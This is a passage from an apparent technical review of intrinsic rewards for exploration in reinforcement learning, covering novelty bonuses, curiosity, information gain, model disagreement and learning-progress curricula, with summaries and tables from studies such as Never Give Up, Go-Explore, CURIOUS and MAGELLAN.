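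If the bonus for a state fades before the policy has learned to reach that state, the agent may never get to the new states beyond it. When Burda and colleagues trained on more copies of a game at once, they limited how much of the extra experience the predictor learned from, so that the bonus would not fade faster. They also used separate value estimates for task and novelty rewards, partly because only the novelty reward changes over time.

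### Bonuses that return every episode

An episodic bonus counts only visits made in the current episode. Every state becomes new again at the next reset, so the agent is rewarded for returning to the edge of the area it explored in earlier episodes. Like a satiation reward, the bonus becomes available again even where the agent has nothing left to learn, but its timing depends on resets rather than on a need.

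*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared episodic and lifetime bonuses in environments that change between episodes. Episodic bonuses worked best when episodes had little in common, and lifetime bonuses worked best when episodes shared more structure. Combining the two was more reliable across both conditions.

*Never Give Up*, a DeepMind agent, combines them by multiplication. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, define its reward as

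r = (episodic novelty) × min(max(α, 1), 5),

where α is a rescaled RND error that measures lifetime novelty. A state that is new in the agent's lifetime can earn up to five times the episodic bonus. For a familiar state the factor is 1, so the agent still earns the full episodic bonus and the total never fades away.

Badia and colleagues tested agents in a maze where every piece of wall changes colour at random at each step, like a noise screen. Agents with RND learned to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the episode, but otherwise moved back and forth between two positions, where the changing colours provided novelty. *Never Give Up* compares observations using a network trained to infer which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. The wall colours don't help the network infer the action, so it learns to ignore them. The *Never Give Up* agent explored the maze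 branch by branch.

A novelty bonus that never fades can interfere with the task. In Pong, a version with a single exploring policy scored −9.4, while a similar agent without the bonus scored 21.0. The full agent learns 32 policies with different weights on novelty and performs the task with the one whose weight is zero. It scored 19.6 in Pong and averaged 8,400 in Pitfall, where earlier agents without special help had never achieved a positive score.

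### Rewarding the step into new territory

Zhang and colleagues reward the agent for crossing from familiar states into unfamiliar ones. Their bonus for moving from s to s′ is

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0),

and the agent earns it only on its first visit to s′ in an episode. N counts visits over the agent's lifetime. A move from a state with 100 visits to a new one earns 0.99, while a move between two equally familiar states earns nothing. The reward therefore concentrates at the boundary of the explored region, and a long corridor offers about as much as a short one. This method, later called NovelD, solved the 12 hardest MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps. The methods it was compared with, including RND, earned nothing on half of them. Ramesh and colleagues caution that leading methods in MiniGrid rely heavily on exact counts of visits within each episode, which come from the simulator.

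The boundary bonus changes how an agent would exploit the noise screen. If the bonus counts exact images, staying at the screen earns nothing, because each pattern is as new as the last. But moving from the familiar dispenser to the screen earns about 0.99 every time, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus by alternating between the two.

### Returning first, then exploring

Go-Explore deals with detachment by keeping an archive of every cell, or group of similar states, that it has reached, along with the best known way to get there. It repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it, explores from there and adds any new cells to the archive. In its main version, it returns by restoring a saved simulator state and explores by acting at random, so the exploration phase needs no novelty reward or trained policy. A separate training phase then turns the best action sequences found during exploration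 into a policy that can cope with random variation.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on 11 Atari games that were hard to explore or that earlier methods had played worse than humans. It scored 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best under the same conditions was 11,618, and 6,954 in Pitfall, where the previous best was 0.

A robotics test compared Go-Explore more directly with a novelty reward. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. Go-Explore quickly found solutions for all four shelves. A count-based agent with the same cells found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. It had discovered how to grasp the object but could not do so reliably. In 18 of 20 runs, it touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment, in which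 an agent's own exploratory actions keep it from returning to a promising state.

Real robots can't restore a saved state of the world, although another version of Go-Explore trains a policy to return to earlier states instead. The method also depends on how it defines cells. If every image had its own cell, the noise screen would fill the archive with useless entries, and if cells were too broad, the agent would miss real discoveries.

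### Novelty without any objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who also worked on Go-Explore, had earlier argued more strongly for novelty. Their method, novelty search, evolves a population of controllers without using the goal at all. It scores each controller by how much its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours in the population and in an archive of earlier ones. The highest-scoring controllers produce the next generation.

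In their best-known experiment, simulated robots had to get through a maze, and the measure of behaviour was where a robot ended up. In a difficult maze, selecting robots that ended up closer to the exit usually led into dead ends. Novelty search nearly always found the way out, because once it had filled a dead end with robots, it could find new end points only elsewhere. It doesn't depend on getting closer to a goal, which can be a misleading guide.

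The case for rewarding novelty is weaker when there are too many ways to be new. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places outside, and novelty search usually failed. The number of possible behaviours also grows quickly as more features are used to describe them. If each feature is divided into ten intervals, two features give 100 combinations and ten give 10 billion. Novelty search succeeded in the closed maze partly because Lehman and Stanley had picked a small space of behaviours in which being different usually meant making progress.

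### A comparison in MiniGrid

In January 2025, Kayal and colleagues compared several intrinsic rewards in four MiniGrid environments. All their agents used PPO and trained for 40 million frames, with five seeds per setting. One group of agents received a compact code for each nearby grid square, and another received images of the same area. For images, the researchers replaced exact counts with counts of short codes computed from each image.

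The largest differences were in DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to reach the goal. The table shows the average number of frames before the first and third successes. The agents with images had a smaller maze, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Added reward | Grid codes: first success | Grid codes: third success | Images: first success | Images: third success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
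| None | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 | 31,000 | 76,000 |
| Visit counts | 496,000 | 783,000 | 93,000 | 144,000 |
| Randomness of actions | 595,000 | 3,301,000 | 27,000 | 125,000 |
| Prediction error | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 | 445,000 | 714,000 |

With grid codes, count-based rewards led to the earliest first success and helped the agent find its way back. Rewarding random actions also led to an early first success, but the third success took about as long as with no added reward. However, results varied widely between seeds. With count-based rewards, the standard deviation for the first success was 550,000 frames, which was more than the average. In two easier environments, these rewards did not make the first success come sooner.

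When the agent observed images, count-based rewards slowed its learning. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to image codes that don't capture the features that matter. They also reused the settings from the grid-code experiments, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

They tested a fifth method, which first learned a set of distinguishable skills without task reward. With grid codes, its agents covered the most positions in most environments but generally earned the lowest task reward. Visiting many places evidently did not teach them to use a key and a door in the right order.

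### When novelty helps and when it hurts

A novelty bonus is most useful when the task reward gives the agent too little guidance. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find and remember an invisible path, with ten seeds per setting. Stepping off the path sent the agent back to the start. The bonus depended on how different each observation was from earlier ones in the episode.

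When agents earned task reward only for reaching the end, the bonus raised the success rate from 17% to 63% for agents with one type of memory network, but only from 14% to 18% for those with another. Success fell from 6% to zero for agents without memory, which could not benefit from exploring because they could not remember the path it revealed.

When stepping off the path brought a small penalty, every type of agent failed completely without the bonus, although the best policy was unchanged. With the bonus, the best type succeeded 58% of the time. But when each step along the path earned task reward, the bonus lowered success in four of the five types with memory, in one case from 75% to 61%. NovelD's bonus, which agents earn less often, did much less harm. In a memory task where the agent could not influence what it saw, bonuses made almost no difference.

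Novelty bonuses can hurt even when task reward plays no part. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. The agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ring but turns off a display, or play with the display, which shows random symbols from which it learns nothing. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the count bonus plays with the display, because this gives more varied observations, even though there are only four possible observations and they repeat.

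Training language models raises a similar problem, because a wrong answer can be as novel as a right one. *ExTra* (2026) therefore rewards novelty only in correct answers. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding novelty directly to the reward made a small language model worse at mathematics. Training separate models to explore raised the average score on five benchmarks from 45.6 to 48.9. Training the original model for four times as many steps raised it to 47.3, so extra training might explain part of the gain. Both methods rely on knowing which answers are correct, but an agent with no final task has no such check on which new things are worth pursuing.

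## Rewards for surprise and for gaining information

A curiosity reward depends on how well the agent can predict a state, whereas a novelty reward depends on how often the agent has met it. An agent earns little curiosity reward for entering a new corridor that looks like all the others, but it can keep earning reward from a familiar lock that opens only sometimes. One version of curiosity reward is given for observations that the agent's model of the environment predicted badly, and another for information that improves the model. The two versions lead to very different behaviour when something is inherently unpredictable.

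### Predicting the next observation

An influential version of the first kind comes from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. At each step:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the observations before and after the action into lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. A second network, the forward model, predicts the new list from the old list and the action. Its prediction is φ̂(s′).
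3. The agent earns r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², half the squared distance between prediction and result, times a constant η.
4. The forward model trains on what happened, so a similar step usually earns less next time.

Suppose η is 1, the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the result is (0.6, 0.2). The agent's reward is (0.4² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.125. If training then halves both errors, the reward for the same step falls to about 0.031.

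Without the encoder, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw images could keep earning reward from unpredictable changes that don't matter to it. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose motion no model can predict pixel by pixel. They therefore train the encoder so that the agent's action can be inferred from φ(s) and φ(s′), an approach *Never Give Up* later used to ignore changing wall colours. The leaves don't help to infer the action, so nothing in this training leads the encoder to represent them. With curiosity as its only reward, an agent completed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

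### Agents trained on curiosity alone

The following year, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, two simulated robots and two 3D mazes. The learning algorithm received no signal that an episode had ended, because an agent can do well in some games just by trying to stay alive. Losing the last life was just another step, which led back to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

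Agents with the encoder described above outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with a fixed random encoder did so in 70%. Beating random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that the curiosity reward often aligns with the score because game designers lead players from one new challenge to the next. In Breakout, for example, each destroyed brick leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict.

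In Pong, a curiosity-driven agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was keeping the ball in play instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both sides, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down and began to cycle through random background colours.

None of these games contained much randomness, so Burda and colleagues built a test that did. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. It never reached the goal with task reward alone, but with curiosity added it usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

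The encoder offers little protection here because the agent itself causes the randomness. Unlike leaves moving in a breeze, a sudden change of picture is good evidence that the agent has just changed the channel, so it is useful for the encoder to represent the change.

### Two sources of surprise

An agent can fail to predict something because it hasn't learned enough (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, but a single prediction error doesn't show which kind caused it.

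The noise screen and the lock from the four activities show why this matters. Suppose the agent predicts the probability of each outcome and receives its squared error as reward, averaged over pixels for the screen. The best prediction for a random black or white pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent receives a reward of 0.25 every time it uses the screen, however long it watches.

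Suppose the agent always knows its current chance p of succeeding at the lock. Its average squared error is then p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 on the first try, 0.25 on the fiftieth and 0 from the hundredth on. Over a hundred tries, the lock earns about 16.7 and the screen earns 25. The dispenser and the puzzle earn almost nothing once the agent has learned what they do. An agent driven by prediction error alone would therefore settle at the screen. Giving curiosity more weight doesn't help, because the lock never earns more than the screen.

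The lock's randomness is also unusual. No amount of data would let the agent predict its fiftieth try, but practice makes the hundredth certain.

### Rewarding information

Information gain rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, calculate it by comparing the agent's predicted probabilities before and after it learns from an observation:

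gain = Σ P_before · log(P_before / P_after),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Their agents start as if they had already made one observation, spread evenly over all outcomes. At the lock, this makes the estimated chance of opening (openings + ½)/(tries + 1). The first failure lowers the estimate from 1/2 to 1/4 and earns 0.14, using natural logarithms. A tenth failure in a row earns only about 0.0002.

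At the noise screen, an agent that tracks each of the 100 pixels separately gets a reward of about 14 for the first pattern, far more than it can get from the lock. By the hundredth pattern, the reward is about 0.005, because one more pattern hardly changes the agent's estimates. The screen distracts the agent at first, but eventually the agent has no reason to stay.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that information gain approaches zero as data accumulates, as long as the agent's beliefs converge on the truth. The agent's value estimates then approach those for the task reward alone. Prediction error is not guaranteed to approach zero in a random environment.

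However, information gain can end before the agent has learned a skill. The agent first opens the lock after about 12 tries on average, by which time the reward for another failure has almost disappeared. Until then, the lock and the unsolvable puzzle have given it the same evidence. If its first success comes on the thirteenth try, it earns about 0.03 and has some reason to continue. But its model assumes a fixed chance of opening, so it can't represent the possibility that practice will help.

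### Disagreement among models

An agent can calculate its information gain only after an observation, which makes planning difficult. It can instead estimate the gain in advance by training several models on its experience and comparing their predictions:

expected gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a prediction. Suppose one model is certain that the lock will open and another is certain that it won't. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0. Trying the lock should therefore provide 1 bit of information, because it will show which model is right. If both models predict 50%, the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0, although the outcome is just as uncertain.

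*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses a simpler measure, the variance among the models' predictions. At the noise screen, all the models eventually predict 0.5 for every pixel, so the variance falls to zero, while the prediction error stays at 0.25.

Rewarding disagreement among models works only if the models differ where the agent lacks knowledge. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) measured disagreement among several value estimates trained on the same targets. The estimates had become so similar that their variance was only about 10⁻⁷, which understated how much the agent could still learn. The method uses approximate visit counts for its reward instead.

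### Tests with noise

*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared seven intrinsic rewards on twelve tasks, five of which included a source of noise that the agent could trigger. In the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, agents rewarded for prediction error, random network distillation or state entropy almost never succeeded. Only plain disagreement and the researchers' refinement of it kept working. Multiplying disagreement by an episodic novelty bonus also brought success close to zero.

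An agent rewarded for disagreement at every step can plan a route that keeps returning to one uncertain junction, even though it could learn most of what there is to learn there in a single visit. Joseph and colleagues' refinement addresses this by subtracting the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps on the planned route already account for. In one MiniGrid task without noise, the refined method had about ten times as many successes as plain disagreement. In another, the state-entropy reward did best, with about twice as many successes as the refined method, but it lost that advantage when there was noise.

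Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, found that noise impaired exploration based on disagreement, although Joseph and colleagues describe disagreement as immune to noise by construction. In a version of Mountain Car, Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy condition, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

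| Reward | Visited without noise | Visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with a learned encoder | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Improvement in the model | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The models' predictions about noise converge only after enough training data, and until then the agent is rewarded for encountering noise. The last row shows Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards learning progress. Noise reduced its performance the least, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy condition is small given how much results varied across the five seeds.

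An agent with a single model can also avoid being drawn to noise if it learns how much of the model's error is unavoidable. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network, the critic, to predict the error that remains after the model has learned from a step. The agent's reward is the model's current error minus this estimate. At the noise screen, the reward would soon be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If the critic's estimate for a noisy place is too low, the agent keeps getting reward there and returns, which gives the critic more data to correct the estimate.

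They tested the method on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same 200-pixel pattern, and the other half showed a new random one at every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five seeds.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to patterns | 6.84 |
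| Few visits to a cell | 5.59 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to positions | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

Agents with the critic spent 70.9% of their last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement. Random movement did well partly because the grid had no obstacles, so an agent could easily drift into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method only in this grid and did not compare it with disagreement, which requires training several models.

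### Which reward suits which environment

Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain, in simulated worlds of 100 states connected by corridors and rooms. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, some had a "source" room with exits to many distant places, and some had a room where actions led to random neighbouring states. They judged the agents by how quickly they found every state, how accurate their models became and how evenly they spread their visits.

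The best reward depended on the world and the objective. In worlds with a sink, novelty led to the fastest discovery, because agents seeking surprise or information tried every action and kept falling back into the sink. In worlds with a source, agents had to return to the same room many times to build an accurate model, and novelty discouraged this. When the researchers changed one world from a straight line of states to a branching tree, novelty went from one of the best rewards for discovery to one of the worst. On average across 135 variants, information gain was best for discovery and model accuracy, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly.

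Surprise and information gain were closely correlated while an agent was learning, but they eventually led to different behaviour. Agents seeking surprise spent much of their time in the random room. Agents seeking information explored well, then behaved more randomly as their reward approached zero.

A weighted sum of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three objectives in every type of world, even with equal weights. The novelty reward continues after information gain runs out, which helps explain this result. Gruaz and colleagues base novelty on a state's share of all visits, not on the number of visits, so it doesn't fade with experience. If an agent visits all 100 states equally often, each visit still earns log 100, or about 4.6.

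These agents had perfect memory, and the researchers tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each reward, objective and type of world. The random rooms also contained only a few states, which soon became familiar. A noise screen with endless new patterns would be a much harder test for the novelty part of the reward.

### Curiosity about a particular question

Information gain fades gradually as the agent's whole model improves, but human curiosity often has a narrower target. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues focus on specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. It requires a known unknown, something a person can think about without knowing the answer. A reader who finds an unexplained dark stain in a novel can wonder how it got there because stains and walls are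 familiar ideas. The curiosity ends when the reader finds out.

This differs from most curiosity rewards because the situation that raises a question is separate from the one that answers it. Ady and colleagues describe someone who finishes a gripping book and goes straight back to the bookshop. Rereading the book would be pointless, but the shop is worth revisiting because it provides new questions. They built a simple agent on this principle and placed it in a grid world with places that induced curiosity and targets that satisfied it. The agent went directly to each target and, over time, also learned to seek the places where curiosity arose.

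Some psychologists cited in the paper also think that people become curious only if they believe they can find the answer. An agent with that restriction might ignore the next pattern on the noise screen, but only after learning that the pattern is unpredictable. It might also give up on the lock, which looks impossible at first.

### What the agent loses when curiosity ends

An agent whose curiosity ends can leave the noise screen and spend its time elsewhere, but it may miss later changes in places it already knows. Gruaz and colleagues tested this by placing a goal in a random state after 2,000 steps of exploration. When they told the agents where the goal was, those that had sought information reached it fastest, because they had the most accurate models. When they didn't, agents seeking novelty found it fastest, because they kept returning to every part of the world. A weighted sum of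 the two rewards, with three-quarters of the weight on information gain, did nearly as well as the best reward in both cases.

An agent can also satisfy its curiosity without becoming skilled. If it is curious about whether the lock can open, its first success answers the question, and its curiosity ends as early as a bonus given only for the first opening would. To keep practising, the agent would need a reward that depends on whether it is getting better at opening the lock.

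## Rewards for getting better

A reward for learning progress depends on how fast the agent's error or success rate is changing. The agent earns it while practice improves its performance and stops earning it once practice no longer helps, either because it has mastered the activity or because there is nothing to learn.

### Progress in prediction

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early reward for improvement. The agent learned to predict its environment and to estimate how reliable its predictions were. It used Q-learning to maximise the expected rate of change of that reliability. Schmidhuber recounts in a later history that he had rewarded prediction errors themselves in 1990. Rewarding improvement instead lets an agent stop exploring both what it can already predict and what it fails to learn to predict.

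Subtracting an agent's recent errors from its earlier ones is an unreliable measure of improvement, because errors also fall when the agent switches to something easier to predict. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to stare at a white wall. Its errors drop sharply, so it earns a large reward without having learned anything.

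Schmidhuber's solution was to compare errors on the same observation. The agent measures its error, lets the model learn from the observation and measures the error again. If the error falls from 0.125 to 0.031, the reward is 0.094. In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner instead had their robot group similar situations into regions and compare its average error in a region with its earlier average there. The leaf and the wall fall into different regions, and the robot's error doesn't change in either.

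Hou and colleagues, whose method lost the least to noise in the Mountain Car test, train a second network to estimate what the model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. At the noise screen, the two are about equal once the model has learned the overall statistics, so the reward averages zero. A single direct comparison with a stored copy of the old model can be negative even when the agent has gained information. Hou and colleagues prove that with the second network's averaged estimate, the reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, among other conditions.

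### Progress in competence

Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish progress in prediction from progress in competence, which measures how much better the agent is getting at reaching goals it has set itself. The agent chooses a goal on an upper level and learns the actions that reach it on a lower level. The reward for choosing a goal is how much closer the agent gets to it, on average, in its latest batch of attempts than in an earlier batch. If attempts can only succeed or fail, the reward is the rise in the success rate. Oudeyer and Kaplan offer this as a model of "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for the pleasure of activities that are neither too easy nor too hard. With this reward, the designer doesn't have to define the right difficulty in advance.

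An agent can become more competent at a task while its prediction error rises. At the lock, the agent's average squared prediction error rises over the first fifty tries because the outcome becomes less certain as the agent improves. A reward for reducing this error would therefore be negative for the first half of the agent's practice, even though its competence rises with every try.

### The four activities with a ten-try window

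Suppose the agent measures competence progress as its success rate over the last ten tries minus its success rate over the ten before that. Its goal at the noise screen is to predict the whole next pattern.

| Activity | Success rate | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| Dispenser, once mastered | 100% | 0 |
| Lock, up to the 100th try | Rises by 1 percentage point per try | 0.1 |
| Lock, from about the 120th try | 100% | 0 |
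| Noise screen | Practically 0% | 0 |
| Puzzle | 0% | 0 |

Competence progress, at least on average, singles out the lock for as long as the agent has something to learn there, which novelty, surprise and information gain all failed to do. But it is small, so if the designer adds it to the dispenser's task reward of 1, it needs a weight of more than 10 before a try at the lock earns more than a use of the dispenser.

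### Choosing goals in proportion to progress

Most agents avoid that problem by using progress only to decide what to practise. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, built a simulated robot arm that does this with four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in space and stacking one cube on another. The agent repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a kind of goal and then a random target of that kind.
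2. It attempts the goal and stores the experience. In about one episode in ten it tests itself instead, on a randomly chosen kind of goal and without exploratory actions, and records success or failure.
3. For each kind of goal, it subtracts its success rate in an earlier batch of tests from the rate in the latest batch. The result is its learning progress, LP.
4. It updates the probability of choosing each of the N kinds of goal:

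P(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|).

The constant ε sets the share of random choices. With ε = 0.2, an agent that found progress only at the lock would choose it 85% of the time and each of the other three activities 5% of the time. The random choices let the agent notice when a goal that was too hard becomes learnable. The agent uses the same probabilities to choose which kinds of goal to train on from stored experience, so a push recorded during an attempt at stacking can serve as practice in pushing. It learns its actions from an ordinary goal reward, which is 0 on success and −1 otherwise.

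In the run that Colas and colleagues describe in detail, the robot learned to reach, then push, then place and stack. Progress in reaching was small after about 10,000 episodes, while progress in placing and stacking stayed small until about 35,000.

Colas and colleagues also added four or seven kinds of impossible goal, which involved pushing cubes that moved randomly out of reach. An agent that chose goals at random then spent only half of its practice on achievable goals when there were four impossible kinds, and about a third when there were seven. The advantage of choosing by progress grew with the number of impossible goals.

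### Bringing back forgotten skills

Neural networks often lose old skills while they train on new ones. If an agent's success rate at the lock falls from 100% to 70%, its progress is −0.3. An agent that chose the task with the highest progress would avoid the lock, just as an agent choosing by expected prediction error avoids a skill it has lost. Taking the absolute value of progress turns −0.3 into 0.3, so the agent returns to the lock and practises.

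This happened in the detailed CURIOUS run, where the robot's success at placing cubes dropped for no obvious reason after about 80,000 episodes. Its absolute progress on that goal rose, and so did the probability of choosing it. To test the effect, Colas and colleagues shifted the robot's perception of one cube partway through training, which spoiled one of its four skills. Agents that chose goals by progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes on average, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random.

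However, the absolute value removes a safeguard. Without the absolute value, losses cancel gains, as they do in potential-based shaping. An agent's progress on a goal, summed over separate ten-try blocks, then equals its final success rate minus its initial one, and so can't exceed 1. With the absolute value, an agent could in principle keep earning reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning a skill. CURIOUS has no mechanism for planning this, because it uses only recent progress and doesn't maximise the total.

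### Noise and delay

The figures in the ten-try example are averages, and individual measurements vary a lot. Near the middle of the agent's practice at the lock, the difference between two batches of ten tries has a standard deviation of about 0.22, more than twice the progress it is meant to measure. Taking the absolute value adds to the problem, because chance rises and falls no longer cancel. If the agent's goal at the noise screen is to guess the colour of a single pixel, and it is right half the time, its measured absolute progress there averages about 0.18, compared with about 0.2 at the lock.

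Longer batches separate the screen from the lock. With 40 tries in each batch, the averages are about 0.09 at the screen and 0.4 at the lock. But the agent can't make its first comparison until it has tried the lock 80 times, and it still measures progress there for nearly 80 tries after mastering it. Colas and colleagues acknowledge this delay in CURIOUS. It makes the robot persist with mastered goals and respond slowly to newly learnable ones.

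### No signal before the first success

Even a perfect measure of past progress can't distinguish a goal the agent is about to achieve from an impossible one, because the agent has made no progress on either. At the lock, only random choice can keep the agent trying until its first success.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, identify a deeper limit of choosing the goal with the most expected progress. This policy is best if all goals matter equally, practising one goal doesn't affect performance on others, and practice doesn't change how fast the agent can learn later. Open-ended learning usually violates the last two conditions. For example, gathering wood may be easy and leave little room for progress, but an agent that can't do it will never build anything from wood.

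Pappalardo and colleagues therefore asked a language model, before training began, which goals would help with which others and which successes would show that a harder goal was within reach. They combined its answers with absolute learning progress and tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources, make tools and fight creatures. In one set of experiments, only one target goal counted. The table shows success after about 1.5 billion steps, averaged over five seeds.

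| Target goal | Progress alone | Progress with the language model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

Agents that practised only the target had no success at the end. The version that used progress alone was at a disadvantage because it could use progress only on the target and chose among the other 255 goals at random. Most of the gain came from advice about which goals would help with others. Advice about which goals were within reach sometimes led agents to start learning earlier but did not reliably improve the final result.

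When all 256 goals counted equally, choosing goals by progress beat both random choice and a preference for goals of intermediate difficulty. The language model's advice helped an ordinary agent learn sooner but made little difference by the end. The advice helped more when the agent could use each skill it had already learned as a single step, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3% and the share of goals achieved at least occasionally from 31.6% to 41.3%.

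### Estimating progress on thousands of goals

An agent with many goals also has to keep its estimates up to date. If it updates a goal's success rate only when it practises that goal, it misses any improvement that carries over from similar goals. Testing every goal regularly would catch this improvement, but testing each of 25,000 goals once every 1,000 episodes would add 1.25 million test episodes to a training run of 50,000. Designers can instead group similar goals and track each group, but they must know in advance which goals belong together.

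In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent predict its own success. In Little-Zoo, a text-based world, the agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water, and raise herbivores and carnivores. One copy of a small language model chooses the actions. Another predicts the probability that the agent will succeed, given a description of the goal and the objects present. This predictor learns from the outcomes of recent episodes, and because it represents similar goals in similar ways, one outcome also changes its predictions for goals the agent hasn't tried. The agent keeps older versions of the predictor and measures its absolute progress on a goal as the size of the difference between the current prediction and an older one.

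The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible because something necessary was missing. Another 16% only required picking something up, and 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved raising a carnivore. Across 500,000 episodes and eight seeds, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups that reached 90% success in every category. An agent that tracked progress separately for each goal never mastered the carnivores. An agent with hand-made groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, because the designers had put all the impossible goals in one group, so the agent rarely picked one when choosing at random.

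Gaven and colleagues also compared predicted and actual success on goals the agents had never practised. The table shows the average prediction error over training, out of a maximum of 1.

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Hand-made groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Raise a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
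| Raise a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The agent with separate records predicts zero success for any new goal. This prediction happened to be correct for carnivores, because the agent never learned to raise one.

MAGELLAN's predictions also sometimes helped when the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was making progress on carnivores at the time, it continued with the new carnivore goals and did about as well as the agent with hand-made groups. If it had stopped progressing on everything, the predictions gave it no advantage, because it still had to find the next learnable goal by chance. The language model had only 248 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the world was built so that similar goals required similar skills. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

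### Whether people follow learning progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik et al., 2021), 382 people played a game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player saw a member of one family and guessed which of two foods it liked. The answer followed a simple rule in two families, depended on a combination of two features in the third, and was random in the fourth. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose which family to play for 250 turns. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the others no learning goal.

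People instructed to learn spent 37% of their free turns on the unlearnable family, compared with 23% in the other group. Ten and colleagues modelled each person's choices using the success rate over the last 15 turns with each family and the change in success rate between the earlier and later parts of that period. A model with both fitted better than a model with either one alone for 71% of the people with the instruction and 74% of those without. The instruction shifted people from favouring high success rates to favouring low ones, but did not change how strongly they followed progress.

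Among people whose choices mainly tracked progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates. The theory predicts this difference, but the researchers inferred people's strategies from their choices rather than assigning them. Quick learners also have more progress to follow, which could explain part of the difference.

### Progress that doesn't show in the results

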